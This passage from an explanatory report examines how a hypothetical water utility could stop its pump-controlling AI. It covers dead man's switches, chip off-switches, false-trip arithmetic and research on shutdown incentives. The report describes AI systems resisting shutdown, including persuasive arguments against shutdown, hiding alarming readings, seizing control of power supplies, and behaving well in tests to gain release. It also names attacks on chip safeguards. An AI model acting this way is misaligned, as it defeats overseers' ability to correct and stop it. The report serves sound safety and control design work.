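If one part of a chip stops, the whole calculation goes wrong, so attackers would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The blocks would also take up little space. Petrie estimates that each needs under 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need under 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100, a widely used NVIDIA AI chip. Ansari thinks a block may need more than 40,000 once designers protect it against attackers who measure its power use to learn its secrets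 or disturb its voltage to make it skip a check.

The design is better suited to controlling smuggled chips than to stopping an AI that controls a water supply. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that a network failure does not stop legitimate users. An AI draining the city's tanks would finish long before its licence expired. Each licence also permits a set number of operations, not hours, so a lightly used chip could run even longer.

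Restarting could be worse because the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. The utility would need new licences after every blackout, possibly with the internet down. In that case, Petrie suggests sending the licences by satellite or carrying them to the site on a storage device. The pumps would have to run without the AI until the licences arrived.

Ansari describes another design, from RAND, in which a chip without a valid licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. If the utility's AI normally needs 20 seconds to compute its settings, it would then take 33 minutes, and the settings would be badly out of date when they reached the pumps. So the stations should reject settings more than a few minutes old.

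### What exists and what is only proposed

Ansari sorts mechanisms for controlling AI hardware by how close they are to use, and places off-switches in chips among those that still need research and development, meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. This fits the low rating Barnett and colleagues gave such controls. The shortest time CNAS estimated has passed, but that estimate assumed a serious effort by leading firms, and the effort may never have started. Ansari also cites an estimate that it would take four more years after a design was ready for enough chips to carry it.

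| Mechanism | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Dead man's controls on trains, flight termination on rockets | In routine use |
| Key erasure in payment terminals and security modules | In routine use |
| Paid licences that unlock features of ordinary processors | Sold commercially by Intel |
| Software that checks where AI chips are | Running on more than 100,000 chips |
| Off-switches spread through an AI chip | A detailed design |
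| Guarantee processors that can disable a chip | A proposal |

NVIDIA makes the location software, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use the software. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, the software only monitors chips, so NVIDIA could not use it to switch off any that it knew smugglers had taken to China.

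Congress is considering a similar measure, the Chip Security Act. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March 2026 version that requires exported chips to have a mechanism for verifying whether someone has diverted them. Periodic inspections would satisfy this requirement.

The industry disagrees even about whether location checks are feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes already run on H100 chips. Foster's account and the prototypes make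 location checks look practical, but they are weak evidence for off-switches, because a chip that can report its location may have no circuit that can stop it.

The utility owns its servers and knows where they are, so it can put a relay on their network connection now and control the relay with an ordinary timer.

### How often the switch trips by mistake

Suppose a station expects a signal every minute, the network loses 1% of signals, and each loss is independent of the others. The station withdraws the AI's authority after three misses in a row. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the expected number of false trips is roughly:

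525,600 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.53 a year

That is about one false trip every two years. If the station waits for five misses, the rate falls to 525,600 × 0.01⁵ a year, or one false trip in about 19,000 years, but a stop can take up to five minutes instead of three.

Neither setting is fast enough for the 90-second surge. If a signal were sent every 10 seconds, five misses would take only 50 seconds, but something would still have to detect the surge first and withhold permission, because the switch reacts to a missing signal. The automatic trip at the relief valve needs none of these steps.

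The calculation also treats signal losses as independent, but real networks tend to fail for a while and then recover. Suppose the network still loses 1% of signals on average, but after one loss there is a 50% chance of losing the next. The year's 5,256 lost signals are then grouped into about 2,628 interruptions, averaging two minutes each. A quarter of these last for at least three signals, and a sixteenth last for at least five.

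| Misses before a trip | Longest delay | False trips if losses are independent | False trips if losses cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 minutes | One in 2 years | 657 a year |
| 4 | 4 minutes | One in 190 years | 329 a year |
| 5 | 5 minutes | One in 19,000 years | 164 a year |

The average loss is the same in both columns, so a supplier who promises "99% of messages delivered" has told the utility very little. Raising the limit from three misses to five hardly helps when losses cluster. A device that takes six minutes to restart after its monthly update would by itself cause 12 false trips a year at any of these settings.

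Engineers would do better to record the signals for several months before connecting the switch to anything. They could then see how often the signals were really interrupted, for how long and why. A second route, such as a radio link beside the cable, would prevent many false trips if it had its own power supply. The station would accept a valid signal from either route, and staff could still stop the AI by withholding the signal from both.

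If each of the 40 stations lost signals independently and had a limit of three misses, the utility would see about 21 false trips a year, each affecting one station. A fault in the control room's computer would trip all 40 at once, so the stored schedules should work when every station uses them together, and the stations should not all change speed at the same moment.

### Two votes out of three

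A dead man's switch can also fail to trip, for example because a relay has stuck. Engineers often deal with both kinds of failure by installing three switches and shutting the system down when at least two trip.

Suppose that at any moment each switch has a 1% chance of wrongly calling for a stop, and that when a stop is needed each has a 1% chance of failing to call for one. If the switches fail independently, the result depends on how many votes the station requires:

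| Rule for stopping | Chance of a false stop | Chance of a missed stop |
|---|---|---|
| One switch on its own | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.0001% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 3% |

Acting on any single vote makes a missed stop extremely unlikely but triples the number of false stops. Requiring all three votes has the opposite effect. Compared with acting on any single vote, the two-out-of-three rule cuts false stops to a hundredth but allows about 300 times as many missed stops, which are still rare.

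Whenever one switch is out for repair, staff have to choose again whether both remaining switches must agree to stop the AI or either can stop it alone. The first option raises the chance of a missed stop to about 2%, and the second raises the chance of a false stop to about the same level. A utility with a well-rehearsed fallback should choose the second, since it should prefer a false stop to a missed one.

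Shared causes of failure limit the benefit of voting, as they do with spare controllers. If each switch has a 1% chance of failing, and 5% of those failures have a cause that disables all three, shared causes add 0.05 × 1%, or 0.05%, to the chance of a missed stop, which is more than the 0.03% from independent failures. Three switches that get their signal from one computer over one cable work almost like a single switch, because they will all lose the signal together.

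### Objections to switches inside chips

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) opposes any built-in way to disable chips remotely. NVIDIA calls such switches a "gift to hackers and hostile actors" because they create a weakness where none existed. Its processors are also used in medical scanners, air-traffic systems and city traffic management, so an attacker who gained control of a universal switch could disrupt all of these. NVIDIA cites the Clipper Chip as a warning. The US government promoted this encryption chip in 1993 while keeping a way to read the messages, and researchers soon found serious flaws in it.

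Supporters can answer part of this. The key to an off-switch need not reveal any data, unlike the Clipper Chip, which gave the government access to private messages. CNAS wanted operating licences mainly for specialised data-centre chips, which would leave out most scanners and traffic signals. In Petrie's main design, the chip stores only a public key, so taking it apart reveals no secret.

Petrie's thousands of blocks mainly defend against people who want to use chips without permission, and do much less against someone who wants to stop chips that other people need. Petrie acknowledges that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the authority's keys would permanently disable the chips, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also raises the possibility that a misaligned AI could use an off-switch to shut down other AI systems.

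Accidental faults could also disable chips. If a chip has 10,000 blocks and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a year, about 1% of chips will stop working each year for that reason alone. Petrie expects manufacturers to control this risk with the methods they already use for a chip's other parts. That seems reasonable for ordinary wear, but a design flaw could affect every chip of the same model on the same day.

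A government or supplier could also abuse the keys, for example by refusing to renew licences during a trade dispute. Ansari considers this the main obstacle to remote disablement, because few countries want a foreign power to be able to switch off their computers. Even the suspicion that chips can be disabled remotely can do damage. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that China's internet regulator had questioned Nvidia over claims that its chips could be shut down remotely. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*, Nvidia has told Reuters that no such feature exists.

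One reply is to divide the keys among several parties, which Petrie suggests as protection against theft. Ansari discusses proposals that would require approval from most or all of a group of governments. But if any three of five governments can renew a licence, three dishonest ones can keep a dangerous system running, and three hostile ones can stop a harmless system by refusing to sign. Requiring all five makes improper renewal harder but lets any one government shut the system down. Dividing the keys reduces the danger from a single thief or hostile government, but whoever sets the number of required approvals still has to decide whether improper renewal or improper shutdown is worse.

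These objections are much weaker against a switch that the utility installs for itself. NVIDIA accepts features such as remotely wiping a lost phone because they are optional and the user controls them. A timer at each pumping station, with keys that only the utility holds, meets both conditions. At worst, an attacker could use it to put the pumps on their stored schedules.

The hypothetical utility's dead man's switch should therefore only withdraw the AI's authority. Erasing the weights should require a separate decision by people who have confirmed that the logs are safe and that an offline copy exists under another key. Before buying servers, the utility should ask whether the chips need licences, how long each licence lasts, and whether the machines can restart after a blackout without an outside connection.

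## Designing an AI that accepts or seeks shutdown

The hypothetical utility's dead man's switch withdraws the AI's authority whether or not the AI cooperates. The city would be even safer if the AI had no reason to interfere with the switch. Researchers have proposed several ways to build such an AI, but so far mostly in mathematics and small simulations. They often write about what an AI wants or prefers as shorthand for how it acts, as Thornley (2024) explains in *The shutdown problem*. This does not imply that the AI has feelings.

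### Why an AI may act to stay on

An AI can resist shutdown without any survival instinct. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on a machine whose goal is to fetch coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The machine will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling the off switch helps it to succeed.

A good fallback can weaken an AI's incentive to stay on, provided the AI's score counts the city's water supply and not just its own work. Suppose the utility's AI earns one point for every hour in which it keeps the water pressure right, and 100 hours of work lie ahead. If there is a 10% chance that staff will shut it down at the start, its expected loss is 10 points, so it would gain by blocking the shutdown if doing so took only 2 points off its score. If the AI also earns points when staff keep the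 pressure right, and staff would manage this in 95 of the 100 hours, the expected loss falls to half a point, which is less than the 2 points it would lose by blocking the shutdown.

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an AI may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, which could outweigh the benefit of staying on. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that knowing how an AI would behave under most possible goals reveals little about how a particular AI will behave. These are good reasons not to treat resistance as inevitable, but the utility has no reliable way to check what goals its AI has learned. In tests, some leading models acted against shutdown, although Thorstad notes that clearer instructions largely removed the behaviour.

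An AI may also resist shutdown through what looks like ordinary advice. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes models that argue against a shutdown by citing the risks of the transition, money already spent, lost institutional memory or users' dependence. At a water utility, some of these arguments would be true. The duty manager could not tell from the argument alone whether the AI was protecting the city or itself, so the utility should use its own drills to estimate the effects of a shutdown.

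The danger is greater if the AI controls the means of stopping it. Thornley lists blocking access to the power source among the ways an advanced AI could prevent a shutdown. If the city also let its AI manage the electricity grid, the AI might, like the one in Perez's desalination scenario, give its own data centre priority in a power shortage because it needs the data centre to coordinate everything else. This would look like sensible engineering, but staff who wanted to cut the data centre's power would have to send the order through the AI. The same problem arises if the AI manages the network that carries the stop command. The AI should have no control over its own power supply, that network or the accounts that staff use to reach them.

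### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an AI would have a reason to let a person switch it off. In the paper's model, the AI is trying to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is. It can act without permission, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the AI off.

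Suppose the AI is considering an unusual pumping plan. The plan has a 70% chance of being worth +10 to the city and a 30% chance of being worth −20. If the AI acts without asking, the expected value is:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

If it defers to someone who always judges correctly, the good plan goes ahead and the bad one does not. When a shutdown costs nothing, the expected value is:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

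The AI can carry out its plan, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer to a person who can switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a fully rational person is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better if the AI thinks the plan could be either good or bad, because the AI learns from the person's decision whether the plan is good.

They set the value of a shutdown at zero, but at a utility that depends on its AI, a shutdown does some harm, c. Deferring is then worth 7 − 0.3c. At c = 20 this equals 1, the same as acting without asking, because the shutdown is as harmful as the bad plan. Above 20, a sensible manager would let even the bad plan go ahead, so asking would achieve nothing.

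People also make mistakes. If the manager makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, deferring is worth:

7 − 0.3c − 13e − 0.4ce

| Cost of a shutdown | Value of deferring if the manager is always right | Error rate at which deferring loses its advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 46% |
| 5 | 5.5 | 30% |
| 10 | 4 | 18% |
| 20 | 1 | 0% |

With a well-rehearsed fallback, the AI would have reason to defer even to a manager who was wrong two times in five, but if a shutdown causes a loss of 10, it should ignore a manager who is wrong one time in five. Dependence on the AI therefore weakens its reason to let staff stop it, as well as making them reluctant to do so.

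The AI can affect how much harm a shutdown would do. If it lets the tanks run low to save electricity, a shutdown becomes more harmful, and by its own calculation the AI has less reason to defer. This could happen even if the AI has no plan to resist shutdown. The protected reserve in the tanks would limit the effect.

An AI's confidence also weakens the case for deferring. If the AI is 99% sure that the plan is good and shutting down is worth 0, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring to a perfect judge is worth 9.9. Deferring to a manager who is wrong more than about 2% of the time is then worse than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. However, an AI that wrongly thinks it knows best would deny a competent engineer an off switch too. Making the AI less certain than the evidence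 justifies does not solve this, because it makes the AI less useful.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any pattern of beliefs and human error. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon had the AI learn people's preferences from their choices. In 1,000 simulations, an AI that kept only its best estimate of those preferences never deferred, while versions that represented their uncertainty sometimes did.

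They also found that an AI can have less reason to defer to people if developers make them choose between options they cannot rank. Suppose the utility repeatedly asks a manager to choose between cheaper pumping and fuller tanks, and does not accept "neither is clearly better" as an answer. The manager may choose differently on different days, and the AI would treat the inconsistency as human error and have less reason to defer. The utility should let staff say that they cannot rank two options.

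The game is a limited guide to design, partly because it assumes that the AI is trying to serve the person, which is often in doubt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the person's decision is the AI's only source of information in their model. An AI with other sources might disable the switch, gather more evidence and then decide for itself. If the utility's AI sends each of 40 stations a setting every five minutes, it sends 11,520 settings a day, too many for anyone to judge. Staff could instead review only unusual plans, such as draining a tank below its normal level.

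### Learning from interruptions without avoiding them

An AI that keeps learning while it works may learn to avoid situations in which staff interrupt it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines how to prevent this in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The goal was a system that would learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them.

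The result depends on how the system scores its choices. Suppose the AI can send water along an eastern or a western route. The eastern route leads to a position where the best next action is worth 10, but staff take over there half the time and choose an action worth 4. The western route is worth 8, and staff never take over on it.

Q-learning, a common method, scores the eastern route by the best action available next. It gives that route 10 and prefers it, whatever staff do there. Sarsa, another method, scores a route by the actions that actually follow, so it gives the eastern route an average of 7 and switches to the western one. The Sarsa system has learned to avoid the place where people supervise it, even though it has no plan to escape supervision.

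Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that the proof requires the system to explore enough and the interruptions not to be so frequent that it never learns what would have happened without them. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, the interruption also has to replace the system's action, not simply freeze the system. Policy-gradient methods, which developers often use to train language models, are like Sarsa in that they are not safely interruptible unless modified.

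The utility can apply this when it retrains its AI. Its records should mark every period when staff ran the pumps, including drills. Otherwise the AI may learn that whatever it did just before a drill leads to higher pumping costs.

This solves only part of the problem, because it concerns what a system learns from temporary interruptions. An AI that has never been interrupted could still work out from general knowledge that a permanent shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal.

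### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley considers an AI that has finished training and understands that people can shut it down. The aim is a system that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Three theorems show why these requirements conflict.

The First Theorem connects an AI's preferences to its actions. Suppose the AI values continuing to run at 10 and being shut down at 4. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, there is a 20% chance that someone will press it, which gives an expected value of 8.8. Reducing that chance to 5% raises the expected value to 9.7, while increasing it to 90% lowers the expected value to 4.6. The AI will therefore try to prevent the button from being pressed, and an AI with the opposite values would try to cause it to be pressed. Most of the theorem's six conditions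 are mild, such as thinking at least one step ahead and preferring a higher chance of a better outcome.

Thornley's Second Theorem limits the obvious solution, which is to make the AI indifferent to shutdown. Thornley imagines an AI that discovers zero to five facts in either a short or a long run. A useful AI prefers more facts to fewer. So if it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with three, it must prefer a long run with four to the short run with three. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, it can be indifferent about at most six. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence the shutdown button.

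The Third Theorem shows that an AI that accepts a loss now for a larger benefit later will, in some cases, also accept a loss now to control the shutdown button later. The more patient the AI is, the greater the loss it will accept. A water controller has to be patient because it fills the tanks at night for the morning peak, so the utility cannot remove this quality without making the AI useless.

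Thornley offers the theorems as a guide to solutions, because an AI that leaves the button alone must break at least one of their conditions. Developers could train the AI to dislike tampering with the button, but Thornley doubts that anyone could confirm the dislike was strong and general enough, given how poorly developers understand what their systems learn. A more promising approach is to drop the condition that the AI can always rank two outcomes or consider them exactly equal. The AI might then have no preference between a short run and a long one, even if the long run became slightly better.

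Thorstad reports that Thornley and colleagues have since trained small systems along these lines to play a game in which they collect coins on a grid and can press a button to make the game longer. Training rewarded them for collecting as many coins as possible in the time they had and for choosing at random between short and long games. They learned to do both almost perfectly. Thorstad objects that they keep choosing at random even when the longer game offers far more coins, which could make such an AI much less useful.

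For the utility, the objection is strongest if the AI controls its own electricity. An AI with no preference about how long it runs might then choose at random whether to keep its servers on or let them fail. If separate equipment powers the servers, the AI does not make this choice, and the loss should be smaller.

Thorstad also argues that the theorems leave out the information a shutdown request gives the AI. A dog that would rather eat something it finds on the pavement may still drop it when its owner says so. Similarly, an urgent request suggests that something is wrong, and an AI that cares about people's wishes would take that into account. This is a fair objection to treating the theorems as proof that an AI will resist, but it is less help to a designer, who would have to show that a particular AI cares enough about people's wishes to give way when it has strong reasons to continue.

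### Putting the stop command above every task

If an AI weighs a stop command against its other work, enough work can outweigh the command. Suppose obeying the command is worth 100 points and each good pump setting is worth 3, so 34 settings are worth 102. An AI that made one good setting every five minutes and planned three hours ahead would score higher by ignoring the command.

Increasing the reward for obeying a stop only postpones the problem. If the reward were infinite, the AI could no longer tell a good setting from a better one, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 5. Benavoli and colleagues therefore argue that obeying a stop must have strict priority over every task. The AI first compares its options by whether they obey the current instruction, and considers how well they do the task only to break ties. Dictionaries order words the same way, putting every word that begins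 with A before any that begins with B, whatever letters follow.

The AI should prefer to be off when someone has ordered a stop, and on when nobody has. If it valued being off for its own sake, it would try to cause a shutdown, and if it valued being on for its own sake, it would try to prevent one.

Benavoli and colleagues warn that an AI may not learn this rule from examples. In a year, the utility's AI goes through 105,120 five-minute cycles and receives perhaps four stop orders. If the records do not show when someone gave an order, the AI will probably learn that people nearly always want it running. The researchers recommend building the priority into the system but do not say how, which is most of the difficulty for a neural network.

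They consider "shut down when told" easier to make an AI's top priority than a broad rule such as "do not kill". Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so an AI that strictly followed the broad rule might never drive. The consequences of a shutdown are easier to plan for. For example, a qualified pilot takes over when an aircraft's autopilot switches off.

The utility's AI should therefore never have to decide whether stopping is safe. If it could delay a stop until it judged the pressure safe, the stop command would no longer outrank everything else. The local controllers and surge protection should make a stop safe at any moment, so that the AI can obey immediately.

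An AI that follows every stop command could still act beforehand to make one less likely, for example by showing staff only reassuring readings. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not deal with time, so it does not rule out such behaviour.

### Making shutdown the AI's own goal

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. Its designers put barriers in the way of shutdown and remove them once the AI has done useful work. If they worry that it might learn to hack, they could keep the shutdown button in a safe that only a hacker could open. An AI that learned to hack would then use the skill to shut itself down before it did any harm.

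Shutdown is easier to define as a goal than human wellbeing. An AI with the goal of making a thousand paperclips might keep using resources to check that it had succeeded, whereas an AI that has shut down can do nothing more. A shutdown goal also works even if nobody notices the danger, which matters because people often fail to press the shutdown button.

Conitzer develops a version in which the AI's main goal is to be shut down and useful work comes second. The AI runs inside a weak barrier, with a simple shutdown button just outside it and a much stronger barrier around both. Any worrying ability should be enough for the AI to cross the weak barrier and reach the button. For example, if the designers fear that the AI will gain unrestricted access to the internet, they can create a web page that shuts it down as soon as it visits.

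Conitzer sets out what would have to be true for this to guarantee safety:

- Every dangerous ability has a weaker form that is enough to reach the button.
- Developers test an AI with the weaker form before they build a stronger one.
- That AI presses the button immediately.
- Developers then stop building stronger systems.

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong. The last one would be especially hard for a water utility to meet. If the AI shut itself down with 12 hours of water in the tanks and no trained crews, managers would probably restart it behind a stronger barrier, which would defeat the purpose of the shutdown.

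For an AI that seeks shutdown, bad behaviour may be the quickest way to get it. At the utility, staff would withdraw the AI's authority if pressure fell dangerously low, so an AI that wanted to stop could let the pressure fall. Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers can learn from such failures and try again. Trial and error is reasonable if the AI produces disturbing pictures, as in their example, but not if it drains a city's tanks.

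They also suggest a "slow shutdown", which reduces the AI's computing power until it can do little harm but does not switch it off completely. Misbehaving would then be a poor way for the AI to get itself shut down. The utility could go further by immediately withdrawing a misbehaving AI's permission to command the pumps but leaving the model running, so that causing trouble would not get it shut down. This might remove the incentive to misbehave, but only if the AI understood the arrangement. It would also forbid staff to switch off a misbehaving AI quickly, which an emergency plan would normally allow.

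The utility's spare controller adds another risk. Goldstein and Robinson mention that an AI might regard all its copies as itself and try to destroy them all. It might also create helper programs that do not share its goal. *Human Control* (2023) therefore counts a shutdown as complete only when the AI and all its subagents have stopped.

Conitzer describes an AI that works well for years without finding its shutdown button. People come to rely on it completely, and then one day it finds the button and quits. Returning to an older version may not help, because the same discovery might let that version quit too. If the utility ran four regional copies, all of them could stop on the same night. Conitzer suggests barriers that an AI either crosses at once or never crosses, which would reduce the danger but not remove it.

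These designs are therefore a poor choice for running the pumps, but they make more sense during development. Goldstein and Robinson suggest testing the development process with shutdown-seeking systems and later giving the deployed AI a different goal. The utility could run these tests in shadow mode, where an AI that shut itself down would interrupt nothing. However, the deployed AI would then no longer shut itself down if it gained a dangerous ability.

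The utility can still borrow the idea of a tripwire. For example, it could create an account that nobody has a reason to use and program the stations to reject the AI's settings if anyone logs in to that account. This would catch careless intruders as well as a straying AI. An AI without a shutdown goal might recognise the trap and avoid it, so the utility could not treat an untriggered tripwire as proof that nothing was wrong.

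### An AI that stops for anyone

An AI that stops more readily is also easier for an outsider to stop. The agent in Perez's account cooperated fully when it switched itself off, but it was obeying an impostor. Giving stop commands strict priority makes this mistake more serious, because one forged message then takes precedence over all the AI's other work.

A harmless message could also trigger a shutdown. Suppose a language model at the utility reads 12,000 maintenance notes a year and mistakes one in 10,000 for an order to stop. Notes such as "shut down unit 4 before cleaning" would halt the whole system about once a year. An attacker who learned which phrases caused this mistake could halt the system every night.

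In the off-switch game, too, the AI's reason to defer depends on who is at the switch. An unknown sender may be wrong far more often than the duty manager, or may want to do harm. However, an AI that judged each sender's competence could also decide that the duty manager was not worth obeying. That risk is another reason to check the sender outside the AI, which should then obey every command that passes the check. If a request to stop reaches the AI any other way, it should forward the request to the control room and keep running. This is safe only because staff can stop the AI without its agreement.

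### How much weight cooperation can bear

Suppose the AI refuses a valid stop command one time in 20, and the independent stop fails one time in 100. If the two failures are unrelated, both happen in one emergency out of 2,000. But an AI that refuses may also try to block the independent stop. If it succeeds in half the cases where it refuses, both fail in about one emergency out of 40, which is 50 times as often.

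The figure of one in 20 would also be hard to establish. Hundreds of successful tests would show only that the AI obeys during tests. Goldstein and Robinson point out that a dangerous AI that can plan might behave well in testing so that people would release it. When the utility calculates whether it can stop its AI, it should therefore assume no cooperation from the AI. The independent stop has to be reliable enough by itself, even against an AI that is trying to defeat it.

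A cooperative AI can still make a shutdown smoother. It can fill the tanks before planned maintenance, list its unfinished tasks and give the crews its latest demand forecast. The crews should check the forecast against their own gauges and be able to manage without it.

Designers can also avoid giving the AI reasons to resist shutdown. They can score it on the city's water supply regardless of who is running the pumps, exclude shutdown drills from its score, and maintain a fallback so that a shutdown causes little disruption. These measures cost little and do not depend on any of the unproven designs.

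The utility should test shutdown both with an AI that cooperates and with one that resists. In one drill, the AI receives a valid shutdown command and staff measure how well it hands over control. In another, engineers replace it with a program that ignores the command, reports false tank levels and keeps sending settings to all 40 stations. If staff cannot stop that program while keeping water flowing, the utility is relying on the AI to cooperate and should reduce the AI's authority.

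## Deciding who may order a shutdown and a restart

Drills can show that staff at the hypothetical utility are able to stop its AI, but in a real emergency someone also has to decide to stop it, perhaps at night and before anyone knows what is wrong. If the duty manager isn't sure who has the authority, the tanks may keep draining while staff make calls to find out.

### Four questions for a stop procedure

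Perez argues that stopping a machine is a legal practice as well as a technical one. Once engineers have built a way to interrupt the AI, the utility still has to settle four questions:

- Who may order a stop?
- What evidence is enough?
- Whose knowledge counts?
- Who reviews the order, and who can end it?

Deciding who may stop an escalator, and when, is simple because anyone may press the button and the danger is plain to see. The decision is harder for aircraft. In 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded every Boeing 737 MAX after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. It acted on preliminary evidence because waiting for a full investigation would have left the aircraft flying for months.

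The more people who must approve a shutdown, the longer it is likely to take. Suppose the utility has five managers, and each has an 80% chance of answering the phone within ten minutes. If all five must approve, the chance of getting a decision in that time is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If any two are enough, it is 99.3%, and if any one is enough, it is almost 100%. One person should therefore be able to stop the AI. Restarting it is less urgent, so the utility can require two people to agree.

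The evidence needed to justify a shutdown depends on the fallback. In the earlier example, a manager with trained crews should stop the AI once the chance of a real threat is just over 1%, while a manager without them should wait until it reaches 40%. If the control room gets two convincing but false warnings a year and one true warning every ten years, only one warning in 21, or about 5%, is true. That is enough for the manager with crews to stop the AI at the first warning. Over ten years, 21 stops at $1 million each would cost $21 million and prevent $100 million of damage.

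The manager without crews needs a second, independent check. If it confirms 95% of true warnings and 5% of false ones, a confirmed warning is true about 49% of the time, which is enough.

According to Perez, AI laws mostly rely on what the regulated company knows. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a member of the public can complain to the authorities, who only have to take the complaint into account. A utility should listen more carefully, because residents notice a dry tap quickly and a pump crew may hear a motor straining. Three calls about low pressure from one district could require the control room to check an independent gauge there.

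### How often people stop harmful AI

Perez's study found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. The database held 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. Perez used 80 to develop the method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 separately. The models assessed whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether anything else could have. Perez settled their disagreements using set rules and personal judgement, then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental.

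People or equipment stopped the AI in 241 incidents. Companies withdrew it in 76 of these, government agencies ordered a stop in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut it off in 34. A technical cut-off inside the system stopped it in only 32.

In the other 972 incidents, nothing stopped the AI. Someone had the means to stop it in 340 of these and did not use them. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing:

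| Type of harm | Legal authority was missing | Technical means were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

The legal figures depend heavily on one coding rule, which counted deepfakes and similar content on platforms as cases of missing legal authority. Claude's explanations cited this rule in 331 of the 506 legal cases. Someone who thinks the real obstacle is detecting such content would classify many of these cases as technical.

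The figure of 80% has weaknesses too. It covers only reported incidents, and a stop that quietly prevented harm is unlikely to reach the database. Interrupting a harm is also hard to distinguish from reacting to it afterwards. For example, Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian counts as a stop, but a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots days after one hit a child does not.

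In about 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what stopped the AI, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez also checked 24 difficult cases where the models had agreed and changed five.

For physical harm, the finding that people mostly lacked the means seems more reliable, because the rule about platform content affects it less. But the 51 technical cases include 18 chatbots, 15 vehicles and 9 robots, so they are only indirect evidence about pumps. They support building the switch before deciding who may press it, though the 340 unused stops suggest that a switch is not enough by itself.

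### Stopping an attack before finding its source

Hugging Face controlled the systems under attack, so it could stop the July 2026 intrusion before anyone knew its source. Stopping the agents themselves would first have required finding out whose they were, and OpenAI took four days to trace them.

RAND explored this problem in a tabletop exercise called "Robot Insurgency". People playing senior US officials had to respond to cyberattacks on infrastructure without being sure who was behind them. The right response depends on the attacker, because shutting down data centres might end an attack by a rogue AI but would do little to stop one by a hostile state, and could add to the damage.

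The utility can avoid much of this difficulty because the duty manager can withdraw the AI's permission without knowing the cause. Staff need to know the cause later, when they decide whether to restart.

Officials should be wary of evidence that comes through the AI, such as its logs. Colgan and colleagues point out that officials may also fail to agree quickly enough that an AI is out of control.

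### What the law allows in December 2026

Perez found a binding requirement to stop AI, or to make stopping possible, in only seven of the forty laws, standards and company policies surveyed. The rules and proposals most relevant to a utility differ on who holds the power:

| Rule | Status | Who may stop the AI | Do they have to weigh the harm to infrastructure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Applies to systems like the utility's from 2 December 2027 | The organisation using it | Not expressly, but the AI must halt "in a safe state" |
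| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | In force | The head of any central government agency can require a stop | Not expressly, but the recipient may refuse for good cause |
| US AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | In a House committee | The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a stop | When writing the rules, but not expressly when ordering a stop |
| California's S.B. 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | The developer | Yes |

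**European Union.** Annex III of the AI Act lists safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity as high-risk. An AI that controls every pump would probably qualify, though its supplier might argue that other equipment handles safety. Under Article 14, the supplier must build in a way for people to stop the AI. Under Article 26, if the utility has reason to think the AI presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

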